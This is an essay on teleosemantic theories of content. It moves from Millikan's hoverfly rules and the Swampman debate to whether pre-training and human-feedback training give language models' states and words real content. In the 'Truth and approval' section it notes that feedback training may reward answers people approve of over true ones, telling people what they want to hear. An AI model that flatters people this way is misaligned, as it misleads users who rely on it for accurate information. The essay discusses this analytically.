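Millikan argues that following this rule is one of the male fly's purposes, even though no fly represents the rule to itself. Her reason is that the mechanism guiding his turns exists today because earlier males reached females by conforming to the rule. She calls such a purpose *unexpressed*. A blind male still has the purpose, although he has no disposition to follow the rule. If a gust of wind turns a male in the right direction, he conforms to the rule by accident, without exercising any ability.

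The quus problem also arises for the hoverfly. Suppose no male has ever met a female whose image crossed his retina at between 500 and 510 degrees per second in one particular direction. Then every successful chase in history fits the "quoverfly rule", under which a male turns by the formula except in that case, when he stays still. Millikan denies that following this rule is the fly's purpose, because the exception did nothing to help ancestral males catch females and so does not help explain their success. Similarly, she says, a red coat lined with fur keeps her warm because of the fur, and adding that it is red does not improve the explanation.

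She then supposes that every normal hoverfly has a blind spot for just those speeds. The quoverfly rule would describe their dispositions exactly, but it would still not be their purpose, because staying still never led to offspring. This lets her answer both of Kripke's objections to dispositions. People can have the purpose of adding even though they make mistakes and cannot handle enormous numbers, just as a male hoverfly can have the purpose of intercepting females he cannot see.

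Millikan thinks that all deliberate rule-following depends on unexpressed purposes. Someone who consciously intends to follow a rule represents it in some way, and that representation must guide her in a particular way. If she needed to represent a second rule in order to follow the first, she would need a third to follow the second, and so on. This regress stops if she has a purpose that she does not need to represent.

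### Rules about the image and rules about the female

Millikan calls the formula a *proximal* rule because it concerns the image on the fly's retina, which is at the surface of his body. By following it, he also tends to follow a *distal* rule, one about the world beyond his body, which is to catch a female if he sees one. Conforming to each rule is among his purposes, because his ancestors conformed to the distal rule by conforming to the proximal one.

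The male hoverfly is much worse at following the distal rule. Males chase pebbles, distant birds and midges as well as females. A rule of chasing anything of the right apparent size would describe their behaviour far better, but chasing pebbles never helped any hoverfly to reproduce. As with the mating display that usually fails, how often a behaviour succeeds does not determine its purpose.

A male that chases a pebble therefore follows his proximal rule correctly and breaks his distal one. The same distinction helps with the frog, because Neander's account of its state corresponds to a rule about how things look, and Millikan's to a rule about what the frog should catch. An animal can have both purposes at once. Neander and Millikan then disagree about which purpose gives the state its content, not about whether the animal has achieved one and failed at the other.

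Creatures can also follow the same distal rule by following different proximal rules. Male houseflies catch females by tracking them rather than plotting a path to intercept them. People can test whether a liquid is acidic in many ways. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, must have relied on different sensory evidence from most other English speakers, but Millikan thinks it would be absurd to conclude that she did not speak English. Reynolds's pigeons may be another example. If both birds had the purpose of pecking when pecking is rewarded, responding to red and responding to the triangle were two ways of achieving it, and the difference between their dispositions does not prove that their states had different contents.

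### Rules that someone has to learn

Unlike the hoverfly, which inherits its rule, the woman in Kripke's puzzle had to learn hers. Millikan's example of a rat that falls ill after tasting soap shows how the solution is meant to extend to learning. A single illness is compatible with many rules, including "avoid the taste of soap until next Tuesday". But the rat inherited a rule to avoid any taste that illness has followed, and that rule has no time limit. Its evolutionary history therefore determines how it should respond to new cases, once learning has determined which taste to avoid.

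This solution assumes, as Millikan admits, that the exception for speeds between 500 and 510 degrees per second really is a complication and doesn't just look like one in our language. We could invent a language in which the quoverfly rule was short and the hoverfly rule needed a special clause. Millikan replies that natural properties really differ from artificial ones, and that defending this piece of common sense is not her task. That is a fair reply to a sceptic whose doubts are only about meaning. Anyone who rejects the distinction altogether will have the same trouble with causal explanations of every kind, including why a fur coat is warm.

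A more specific objection is that past success may settle the rule only for past cases. If no ancestral male ever met a female passing at 505 degrees per second, then what he would have done at that speed does not help explain past success. Leaving out the exception makes the rule simpler, but so far that is our only reason to apply the rule at 505. The distal rule provides another. A female passing at that speed is still a female, and the formula leads the male to her by the same geometry at 505 as at 500 or 510. If he stays still, he will miss her. The simpler rule is therefore also the one that would serve the same end at 505, in the same way as it did in past cases.

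The same argument can help with addition. People usually add to find out how many things there are. A farmer with 68 sheep in one field and 57 in another has 125 sheep. If the answers to smaller sums were useful to her because they matched what she would have found by counting, then 125 is useful for the same reason, and the answer 5 is not. The sceptic can ask why she should have been interested in the number of sheep and not in some quus-like substitute, but this is again the general doubt about natural properties.

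It is harder to explain how learning gives a person the purpose of adding. Millikan states the rat's inherited rule, but for humans she says only that we must have some very general inherited rules for forming concepts, which she leaves to psychologists to discover. If those rules, applied to ordinary arithmetic lessons, imply that the pupil should add, then the pupil means plus. But if they imply only that she should give answers that agree with her lessons, plus and quus still fit equally well. Millikan also considers the question of how we know that we do not all mean quus. She replies that if we did, our word "plus" would mean quus too, and we would express this by saying "we all mean plus". Her reply deals with a doubt about knowledge, but it does not explain what makes plus the meaning.

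*How* someone learned to add may matter here. One child might memorise the answers to a few hundred sums, while another learns to add in columns and carry. Both may get every sum in the lesson right. The first child is like the adding machine that looks up its answers in a table, and nothing about her past successes extends to 68 + 57. The second child got all her answers by one procedure, which also applies to 68 + 57. If reward or correction preserved that procedure because it gave the right totals, it has the function of giving the right total here too, even if she has never used it on these numbers. So Millikan's solution carries over fairly well to rules that a learner follows by a general method, but poorly to rote learning, unless the child was also trying to do what her teacher does.

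A child may also learn a slightly wrong method, such as carrying correctly except when a column adds up to exactly ten. If most of her answers are right, her teacher may never notice. Her dispositions fit the faulty rule, and the selection that took place in her lessons may have favoured it, since she got through them by following it. Yet we would normally say that she is adding badly, not that she is doing something else well. To say so, we need a purpose that her own successes did not supply. A mechanism for learning from others could supply it if it gives her the function of doing what her teacher does, as a sea otter's learning gives a pup the function of eating what its mother eats. For that function to be addition, the teacher must have meant plus.

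## Learners without a history of selection

The rat that avoids soap and the sea otter pup both learn through mechanisms that natural selection favoured, and Millikan's explanation of what their habits are for depends on that. But a creature could in principle have an excellent learning mechanism by accident, and the best-known example of this is imaginary.

### Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. Nobody can tell this copy, Swampman, from Davidson. It leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles.

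Davidson himself denied that Swampman has any thoughts at first. Swampman can't *recognise* friends he has never met, and he did not learn the sound "house" from anything to do with houses. Other philosophers kept the story but drew the opposite conclusion, and used it against teleosemantics:

1. According to teleosemantics, a state has content only if a history of selection, through evolution or learning, has given something a suitable function.
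2. When Swampman appears, he has no history of either kind.
3. So teleosemantics implies that he has no thoughts at that moment.
4. But he does have thoughts, because he is physically just like Davidson and behaves as Davidson would.
5. So teleosemantics is false.

According to *Swampman, Teleosemantics and Kind Essences* (Papineau, 2022), the idea behind step 4 is that representation surely depends on how a cognitive system is now, not on where it came from.

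Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) points out that Swampman lacks both an evolutionary history and a history of individual learning. He can acquire only the second during his life.

### What his habits are for

Suppose someone fits a new lock that sticks to Davidson's front door. Swampman pushes and pulls, then happens to lift the handle as he turns the key, and the door opens. A week later he lifts the handle straight away. He also eats an unfamiliar berry, falls ill and cannot bear the taste from then on. In an ordinary person, we would attribute lifting the handle to operant conditioning and the aversion to classical conditioning.

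Neither habit has a derived function, and more practice won't give it one, because a habit can inherit a function only from a mechanism that already has one. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, reports that for Millikan and Neander, Swampman can at best "replica-learn". Unlike the rat that ate soap, he inherited no general rule that determines how he should respond to an illness. If creatures like him had children, natural selection could begin to favour their learning mechanism, and their descendants' habits could then have derived functions.

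However, the door trick can acquire a persistence function in a single round of trial and error, if opening the door preserves one connection in Swampman's brain while a rival connection disappears. The two connections must belong to a population in Garson's sense. This account does not give the aversion to the berry a function, because it does not cover classical conditioning.

Persistence functions also don't depend on whether the learning mechanism is any good. Evolution did not build in Swampman's standards of success, so he has sensible rewards only by luck. Another swamp creature might have a brain that strengthens any connection that leads to injury. It touches a hot stove, gets burned and soon touches stoves whenever it can. Getting burned explains why this connection outlasted its rivals, so the habit is apparently *for* getting burned. Garson and Papineau might accept this, since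 they accept that a cocaine habit is for getting cocaine. But they can add that the cocaine habit comes from conditioning, which evolved to bring in real rewards. The swamp creature's learning mechanism did not evolve, so on their account its learning has not gone wrong in any way.

### Content that comes with success

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, requires more than survival in the brain. Leaving aside what designers intend, he holds that a result is one of a system's *task functions* if the system produces it robustly (from various starting points and despite disturbances) and if producing it has had consequences that help explain why the system still does so. Those consequences can work through natural selection, learning, or the individual organism's survival, so a creature without ancestors can acquire task functions.

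Shea imagines two monkeys that lightning creates in a swamp. One reaches for any grape it sees and grasps it. The other robustly reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. At first, Shea argues, nothing makes one monkey right and the other wrong, since each does exactly what it is disposed to do. That changes once grasping grapes has fed the first monkey and reinforced its way of reaching. If a brain injury then made it reach too far to the right, it would be failing, and we could explain the failure by saying that a brain state misrepresents where the grape is. For Shea, content serves to explain success and failure, so there is no content until something counts as success.

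On this view, Swampman's states gain content bit by bit, as he deals with one thing after another. Shea sets no minimum number of successes and says this kind of stabilisation comes in degrees. His account also covers the aversion to the berry, because he includes behaviours stabilised by the bad results of doing the opposite. But he excludes coincidences, so if an infection made Swampman ill and the berry was harmless, the aversion would seem to have no function at first. On Millikan's account, a real rat's aversion has one even then.

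The table compares the three accounts of function, adding a skill that Swampman had from the start because Davidson had it.

| | Opening the door | Avoiding the berry | Tying his shoelaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived functions | never | never | never |
| Persistence functions | once the connection has outlasted a rival | never | only if rival connections arise and lose out |
| Shea's task functions | once success has reinforced the trick | once the berry's effects have put him off it | once tying them has been reinforced or has helped keep him alive |

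Shea's theory explains states like those that guide a reaching arm, not conscious thoughts. He allows that Swampman might think from the first moment, but accepts that the simpler states start without content. He finds this easier to accept than the usual teleosemantic view, on which a creature with no evolutionary history would still represent nothing after a long life of learning. He notes that memories and friendships also depend on history, and that Swampman would soon have real ones.

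Davidson had written that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire the right causal history, though he did not mean a history of selection. Lalor thinks very little time is enough. Suppose Swampman appears just as Davidson was about to wave away a fly. If there is a fly, he sees it and keeps waving; if there isn't, he stops. Lalor argues that this feedback is already a causal reason why the structures that control his hand persist, so within moments his state is about the fly. He can learn without error, as someone might ride a bicycle on the first try.

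Lalor's argument seems to confuse an act with the ability behind it. Feedback from the fly explains why Swampman *keeps waving*, but not yet why he still has the ability to wave at flies, which he would have kept even without the fly. Shea's account and Garson and Papineau's both require consequences that explain why a disposition or a connection lasts, and that usually takes longer than a single wave.

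### Whether the intuition matters

Even if Swampman soon acquires content, critics can still ask about his first moment. Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), answers that the example is "not even the start of an objection". He regards teleosemantics as a scientific reduction, like the discovery that water is H2O. Chemists don't need to worry about an imaginary world where a different chemical fills the lakes and quenches thirst. Likewise, we can't learn what beliefs are in the actual world from an imaginary creature that behaves as if it had them.

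Shea thinks this reply needs more support, because Papineau grants that we could explain behaviour just as well by creatures' present properties, which Swampman shares. If so, it is unclear why we should identify content with the historical properties rather than the present ones. Shea answers that the present properties explain less, because so many other things in nature have them too.

Millikan argues that no science could cover both humans and Swampman. We can learn about most humans by studying a few, because humans inherit copies of the same genes and similar pressures have kept them alike. Swampman, by contrast, resembles Davidson because the two have the same inner structure. From Swampman we could infer that Davidson speaks French with an accent, but nothing connects Swampman with humans in general. She writes that if Swampman's brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as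 much its function as thinking is. Shea objects that humans are physical objects as well as members of a species. The law of gravity applies to a falling Swampman just as it does to us, so Millikan still has to show that generalisations about content depend on ancestry when those about falling don't.

Millikan has another argument, which doesn't rely on species. Swampman has a state that we would like to call a thought about Davidson's wife. It can't be about whoever actually causes it, because one day he may mistake her sister for her in the garden. If it is about whoever *would* cause it, we have to decide which possible meetings count. If we count meetings with anyone, the thought is also about a look-alike in Australia. If we count only meetings with people nearby, we have to say how near, and whether he may wear glasses. Millikan sees no principled way to choose without looking at the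 past. This is a direct reason to doubt step 4, since it suggests that Swampman's present state does not determine what he is thinking about.

In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, the philosopher Dan Ryder tries to make step 4 less tempting. He recalls Dretske's example of a whirlwind that happens to assemble a perfect copy of his Toyota. The copy's fuel gauge does not represent how much fuel is in the tank, because it isn't for anything. Ryder then compares the brain with a machine that takes a mould of a hat and produces a small plastic model. The model represents the hat's shape because the hat was its template and the machine is for copying shapes. If the machine breaks down and produces a lump that looks like Elvis, the lump does not represent Elvis. On Ryder's theory, the outer layer of the brain builds models of regularities in its surroundings in a similar way, but Swampman's models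 had no templates.

Ryder still allows Swampman beliefs, but ones that are neither true nor false. Swampman's states play the causal roles of beliefs and desires. His models also fit the world, though only by luck, as a rock might happen to have the shape of Davidson's house, so we can usefully predict what he will do *as if* his states had content. This view preserves much of what people want to say about Swampman, though Ryder admits that it depends on his theory of the brain, or one like it, being right. Learning would give Swampman templates, but his brain would still not have evolved to make models, so on this theory his new states would apparently lack content too.

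### The first of its kind

Papineau conceded that *actual* Swampmen would threaten his theory. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that many real creatures have been like Swampman in the relevant way, because for every type of representation that evolved, there must have been a first animal to have it. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a new internal state, which occurs when a certain predator is near and makes the animal flee. The state has no history of selection in this animal, but once the animal survives and passes it on, it has a history one generation long in the offspring. Teleosemantics therefore seems to imply that the offspring represent the predator and their parent does not, although they all behave alike.

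This version escapes the reply that Swampman is fictional, but it less clearly meets Papineau's standard for a real threat. He allowed that a theory can set aside a few odd cases to stay unified, as we might with rare molecules of heavy water. Peters answers that first animals are not a lone exception, since there is a first animal for each type of representation. But each is still only one animal compared with all its descendants. The intuition is also weaker here. Swampman seems to have thoughts because he is just like someone who does, whereas few people have firm views about whether a primitive animal's new state represents anything.

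Those who deny that Swampman has thoughts, as Millikan does, can answer the new version in the same way. They can say that the first animal did not represent the predator, just as the first heart to pump blood did not yet have pumping as its function. Peters argues that this answer creates a problem for anyone who, like Dretske in 1995, also explains conscious experience as a kind of representation. The first animal would then have no experience where its offspring did, yet behave identically, so experience would seem to make no difference to behaviour.

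Peters suggests in a note that the argument could be retold with one individual who is physically identical before and after learning. Ordinary learning does not fit this description because it changes the brain. The closest real case is probably an animal that gets something right the first time, and whose success then merely preserves a connection it already had.

### Functions without history

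Another way to deal with Swampman is to drop history from the theory of function. This has some appeal. As Lalor mentions, Christopher Boorse suggested in 1976 that if we discovered that lions had come into existence by chance, we would not withdraw everything we had said about the functions of their parts. Marshall Abrams defended a teleosemantics without natural selection in 2005. Bence Nanay proposed in 2014, as Shea reports, that an item's functions are the effects that *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. On a view like Nanay's, Swampman's heart has a function from the start, and so does any habit that would help him survive and reproduce, whether or not he learned it.

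Shea raises several difficulties for forward-looking functions. Almost any effect would increase fitness in some circumstances, and we seem to need to appeal to the circumstances in which the organism's ancestors lived to say which ones matter. A future benefit also cannot explain why an animal behaves as it does now. Michael Tye proposes that the content of Swampman's states depends on what they track while he is functioning well in the place where he has settled. This proposal has a related problem. Peters imagines a creature that always flees from a harmless slithery animal. One day these animals catch a disease that would kill the creature. Fleeing now helps it, so on Tye's proposal its state suddenly represents the animals, although nothing about the creature has changed.

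Garson and Papineau object that functions without history have trouble accounting for malfunction. Suppose a small stroke damages the connection behind Swampman's door trick, and he stands on the step pulling at the handle. If the connection's function is whatever it can now do for him, it has no function, so it isn't malfunctioning. Nanay can reply that the connection would help if it worked. But Swampman's earlobes would help him if they could detect poisonous gas, and they aren't malfunctioning. Nanay could count only possibilities close to the actual situation. But the worse the damage, the more remote the possibility in which the connection works, so a connection with bad enough damage would no longer count as malfunctioning. Persistence functions don't have this problem, since even a badly damaged connection is still the one that lasted because it opened the door.

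## Artificial systems that are built and then trained

Cappelen and Dever's book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) begins with a woman called Lucie, who applies for a mortgage. A program called SmartCredit gives her a very poor score of 550, and the bank turns her down. SmartCredit is a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. The developers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. The network produced a score for each case, and the program adjusted the weights to bring that score closer to the assessor's. With other training data, the same program could have learned to identify people's political affiliation or favourite films. Lucie wonders what makes 550 a measure of her creditworthiness.

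### Intentions, rewards and use

A function could come from what the developers intended, what training rewarded or what users keep the system for. SmartCredit's developers wanted it to measure creditworthiness, training rewarded it for agreeing with the assessors, and the bank might keep it because it reduces losses on bad loans. These three sources usually agree. But suppose the assessors marked people down for changing jobs often, as Lucie has, but she would have repaid her loan in full. Then training shaped the program to give her 550, but the score is wrong by the developers' standard. The bank has no reason to drop the program, since it never finds out that Lucie would have repaid.

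On Shea's account, a result can be a system's task function through feedback or simply because someone designed the system to produce it. Design functions are of limited help in explaining content, because a designer's intentions already have content. If a score of 550 means poor credit only because the developers meant it to, its meaning comes from their intentions, as with a fuel gauge. People also set up the feedback, but it can stabilise something other than what they intended.

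In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) point out that theories that base content only on evolutionary history will struggle with artificial systems. They think Shea's theory does better because it bases content on learning and design too.

Continued use most resembles another process Shea recognises, in which a result helps a system to persist. Companies tend to retire models that nobody uses. Rival models also compete for customers, so they might form a population in Garson's sense. But customers keep or drop a whole model, so their choices help explain why it is still running, not why it has one internal state rather than another. Training is a better place to look for the functions of particular states.

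### Whether pre-training is selection

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. In pre-training, developers feed it passages from a vast collection of human writing and have it predict each next word. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability it assigns to the word that actually came next.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe this as a form of artificial selection. Weights that reduce errors tend to last, much as traits that increase fitness do, and the function of a set of weights depends on how it helps to reduce errors. Goldstein and Levinstein recognise the important difference that mutations are random, whereas the algorithm moves the weights in the direction that reduces error. They don't think this matters to teleosemantics, because both processes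 give a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

They are probably right that randomness doesn't matter, but the lack of rivals may. Natural selection and trial and error both produce variants and keep some of them. The pre-training algorithm adjusts a single network by calculating which small change would reduce its error. The other possible changes are never made, so the actual weights have no rivals to outlast. This isn't selection on Kingsbury's definition, which requires copying. It is also hard to see how pre-training could create persistence functions, which require rivals.

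Pre-training could still create functions in other ways. Shea requires only that the consequences of what a system does help explain why it still does it, and a network's earlier successes and errors help explain its present weights. Predicting well may also be what Millikan calls a derived function of each network, since people keep using this kind of algorithm because it produces networks that predict well. Pre-training resembles classical conditioning in that both change connections without testing rivals.

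### A probable falsehood

The standard of pre-training can conflict with the developers' standard. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives an example. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard. Given the words "the capital city of Poland is", a language model that has not been retrained continues with "Warsaw". The completed sentence is false, but "Warsaw" is still the most probable next word because most people would complete the sentence that way.

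The model has done what pre-training shaped it to do, and nothing in it is broken, but it has failed by the standard of developers who wanted correct answers. If a computer fault had made it write "Kraków" instead, the sentence would have been true, but the model would have failed by the standard of pre-training.

The choice of standard affects what the model's internal states represent. For example, the state that leads it to write "Warsaw" may represent that "Warsaw" is the likely next word, which is true, if the state's function is only to help predict words. If its function is to help the model answer correctly, it may instead represent that Warsaw is the capital, which is false.

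### What human feedback adds

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition would only lead to more Chinese words. A model that learns only from text seems to have the same problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call this the vector grounding problem, because a language model works with vectors, or lists of numbers, that reflect how words occur together.

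Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models can solve the vector grounding problem. One requirement is a causal connection between the model's states and the things they represent. Most people have never come across enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain of testimony.

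The other requirement is a function that concerns the world, so that a state can be wrong about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that predicting words is only a model's *proximate* function, but that it can also have *ultimate* functions, which it performs by predicting words. A second stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, could supply these:

1. Developers choose prompts, including factual questions that have only one true answer.
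2. The model produces several answers to each prompt.
3. People rank the answers by standards such as truthfulness and harmlessness.
4. The developers use these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rank any answer.
5. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the truth of the answers therefore helps determine how the weights change, and that the model acquires the ultimate function of producing true statements. It misrepresents the world when it produces a false one. The model can have this function even if it often fails to perform it, just as a mating display can. This stage also looks more like trial and error than pre-training does, because the model produces different answers and the training favours some over others.

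Coelho Mollo and Millière consider CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, a worse candidate for having states about the world than a text-only model trained on human feedback. Although CLIP learns from images as well as text, they see nothing in its training that would give it a function concerning the world. This is hard to accept, since a caption usually belongs with a picture because it correctly describes what the picture shows.

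#### Truth and approval

The argument is weakest where it moves from people's rankings to truth. People rank answers using what they believe or can look up. If Poland moved its capital, someone who hadn't heard would still prefer the answer "Warsaw". Goldstein and Levinstein describe this second stage as training models to tell people what they want to hear, and note that neither stage puts direct pressure on a model to represent the truth.

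The people who rank answers sometimes make mistakes, and the answers they approve of are then rewarded even when they are false. The history of reward therefore seems to support the function of producing answers that people approve of, rather than true ones. If the rankers were always right, the same answers would be both true and approved, and the rewards could not favour one function over the other.

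| Standard | "Warsaw" | "Kraków" |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: the probable next word | success | failure |
| Feedback from people who have not heard the news | success | failure |
| Developers who want true answers | failure | success |
| Users who keep the model to look up facts | failure | success |
| Users who keep it to imitate how people write | success | failure |

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that developers rely on people's rankings because people are usually right. If the procedure exists to make models truthful, its products can have the derived function of giving true answers. This is a good reply, but it explains the function partly by the developers' purposes, not by feedback alone.

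#### Grindrod's doubts

Grindrod (2024) doubts that either stage of training gives a model's states content about the world. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (*Synthese*), he imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would presumably still become good at predicting the next word, so he concludes that learning to predict words does not give a model a function concerning the world.

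But a function depends on a system's actual history, and most of what people write is about something. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model might predict the words of a physics textbook better if it represented some physics. The artificial language shows that a model can learn to predict words without representing the world, but it doesn't show that actual models do so.

Grindrod objects that human feedback is a relatively marginal procedure, because pre-training produces most of what impresses us about language models. GPT-3, for example, improved on the best earlier results in a range of language tasks with pre-training alone. He finds it odd that so small an addition should determine whether a model has content.

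Yet a small event can make a large difference to function. On Millikan's account, a single illness gives a rat the function of avoiding soap. The objection is stronger when applied to particular states. If pre-training built most of a model's states, feedback can have given new functions only to the states it changed, or those it left in place because they helped produce approved answers. This resembles Dretske's idea that learning recruits a state that already exists. But we can't tell which states were recruited just from knowing that a model received human feedback.

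#### Standards that a user sets

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that a user's prompt can also give a model a function concerning the world. In an experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colours, and it then produced suitable codes for other colours. The task has a standard of success beyond predicting words, because a code can be right or wrong for a colour.

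A prompt does not change the model's weights, and what the model learns from it does not last. Coelho Mollo and Millière still count this as learning, citing research that finds it equivalent to a temporary adjustment of the weights. But such learning, like Swampman's wave at the fly, is hard to fit into a theory that requires a function to explain why a disposition persists.

### Matching the world and using the match

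Williams approaches the question through *structural correspondence*. A model's states correspond structurally to things in the world if we can pair the states with the things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. For example, distances on a map match distances on the ground. Rats have brain cells that respond to particular places, and the cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Some researchers think rats use this pattern to plan routes.

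Correspondence is not enough for representation, because it is too easy to find. By chance, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids. Williams therefore requires the system to use the correspondence, which involves two conditions:

- The relations among the internal states must affect what the system does next.
- The system's success must depend on how well those relations match the relations among the things in question.

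Language models tend to have similar internal states for the names of similar colours, but those names may also occur in similar sentences. A model might succeed because its states match how people use colour words, in which case the states' match with the colours themselves would be a by-product.

To apply the second condition, we need to know what counts as success, which Williams thinks is determined by training history. After pre-training alone, success means producing probable words, but human feedback can add the task of answering accurately.

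Williams leaves open whether models with only pre-training represent anything besides words. A model that has to continue a text in the style of someone who is bad at geography might first represent the real capital of a country and then choose a plausible wrong answer. It would then be representing the world as a means of predicting words. But a model could also rely on patterns among the names of countries and cities without representing any geography.

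He proposes an experiment to decide between these possibilities. Researchers would alter a model's internal states to match either real geography or word statistics more closely, then see which change improved its performance more. The test works only where geography and word statistics differ. For example, people may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers should judge a model with only pre-training by how probable its answers are, and a model whose feedback rewarded truth by whether its answers are true.

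Yida Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2023. When they moved models' internal states away from those that best matched a city's true location, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the states closer helped only a little. Williams points out that the models had learned only to predict words, although the researchers measured success by true answers. The experiment also did not compare the effects of matching geography and matching word statistics.

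### A model that learned Othello

Goldstein and Levinstein rely on an experiment with the game Othello by Kenneth Li and colleagues, which Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Li's team trained a language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to assign high probabilities to legal moves. The researchers had left out of its training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and the model did equally well on those games, so it had not simply memorised the games it was trained on.

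The researchers then trained a *probe*, a separate program that received only the model's internal activity, to work out whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. This alone did not show that the model was using information about the board, because the model's activity might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probe could have worked out the position from those moves.

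To test this, the researchers altered the activity that the probe relied on, as if a disc had changed colour. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that position. This is strong evidence that the model uses these states to choose its next move.

The evidence from later work is more mixed. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research by Neel Nanda as further evidence that the model represents the board internally. But according to Goldstein and Levinstein, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that models can do well on the existing tests even though some of their internal models are less coherent than others. The 2024 study covered navigation and logic puzzles as well as games.

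The experiment does not settle what the states represent. A state might represent that square D3 is black, or only that the moves so far permit some continuations and exclude others. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the rules of Othello are like a language in which some moves are grammatical. Since the list of moves determines the position, whenever one content was correct in training, so was the other, and predicting moves successfully could not favour either.

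Coelho Mollo and Millière think the model's states can be about the game. They argue that learning the rules is the most efficient way to predict the moves, and that discs and squares are not parts of language. This may be right, but the efficient method could still be a way to track which strings of moves are legal.

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. If the model goes into the same state after all of them, that is a better reason to think its states represent the board, because the position is what the sequences have in common, much as a hawk is what the changing cues for Dretske's bird have in common. Vafa's tests bear on this argument because they draw on a theorem about when two strings allow exactly the same continuations. If a model treats two sequences that lead to the same position differently, there is less reason to say that it represents the position.

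### When models resemble one another

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that the internal states of different models are approaching the structure of a single underlying reality. They found that as models become larger and more capable, their internal states become more alike, even when some learn from text and others from images. To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs and check whether pairs of inputs that produce similar states in one also do so in the other.

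Landau and Keren object that similarity between two models does not show what either represents. Even if the models have similar states because both respond to the same feature of their training data, Fodor's disjunction problem still arises for those states.

They add that some of the resemblance may be accidental. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models offer more opportunities for chance matches. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, although some of the more local ones remained. Landau and Keren recommend that researchers identify particular states, find out which parts of the model use them and explain how those states contribute to success at a task.

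### What the model's words mean

Grindrod argues that a model's words might be meaningful even if its internal states represent nothing outside language. He thinks we should judge a model's sentences by theories of language, not by theories of mental content. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has not used the sentence, but he thinks a language model has more in common with an ordinary speaker than with the ant.

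One theory Grindrod uses is Millikan's account of language, on which people keep using a word because doing so benefits both speakers and hearers. A declarative sentence, for example, has the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A new use of a word belongs to the same history as earlier uses if the word's past usefulness helps to explain why it appears now. Language models learn from records of how people have used words, so Grindrod thinks their outputs can meet this condition. The ant's marks do not meet it, because they resemble words only by coincidence.

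Grindrod denies that a very simple model, which chooses each word based only on the one before, uses words meaningfully. He argues that its analysis is too shallow to capture why people use words as they do. But this looks like a difference of degree, since the simple model also produces words only because people found them useful enough to write down.

If Grindrod is right, the model's "Warsaw" refers to the city, and its sentence about the capital is false, whatever its internal states represent. The standard that the sentence fails comes from the long history of people using such sentences to tell one another things, not from the model's training or its developers' plans.
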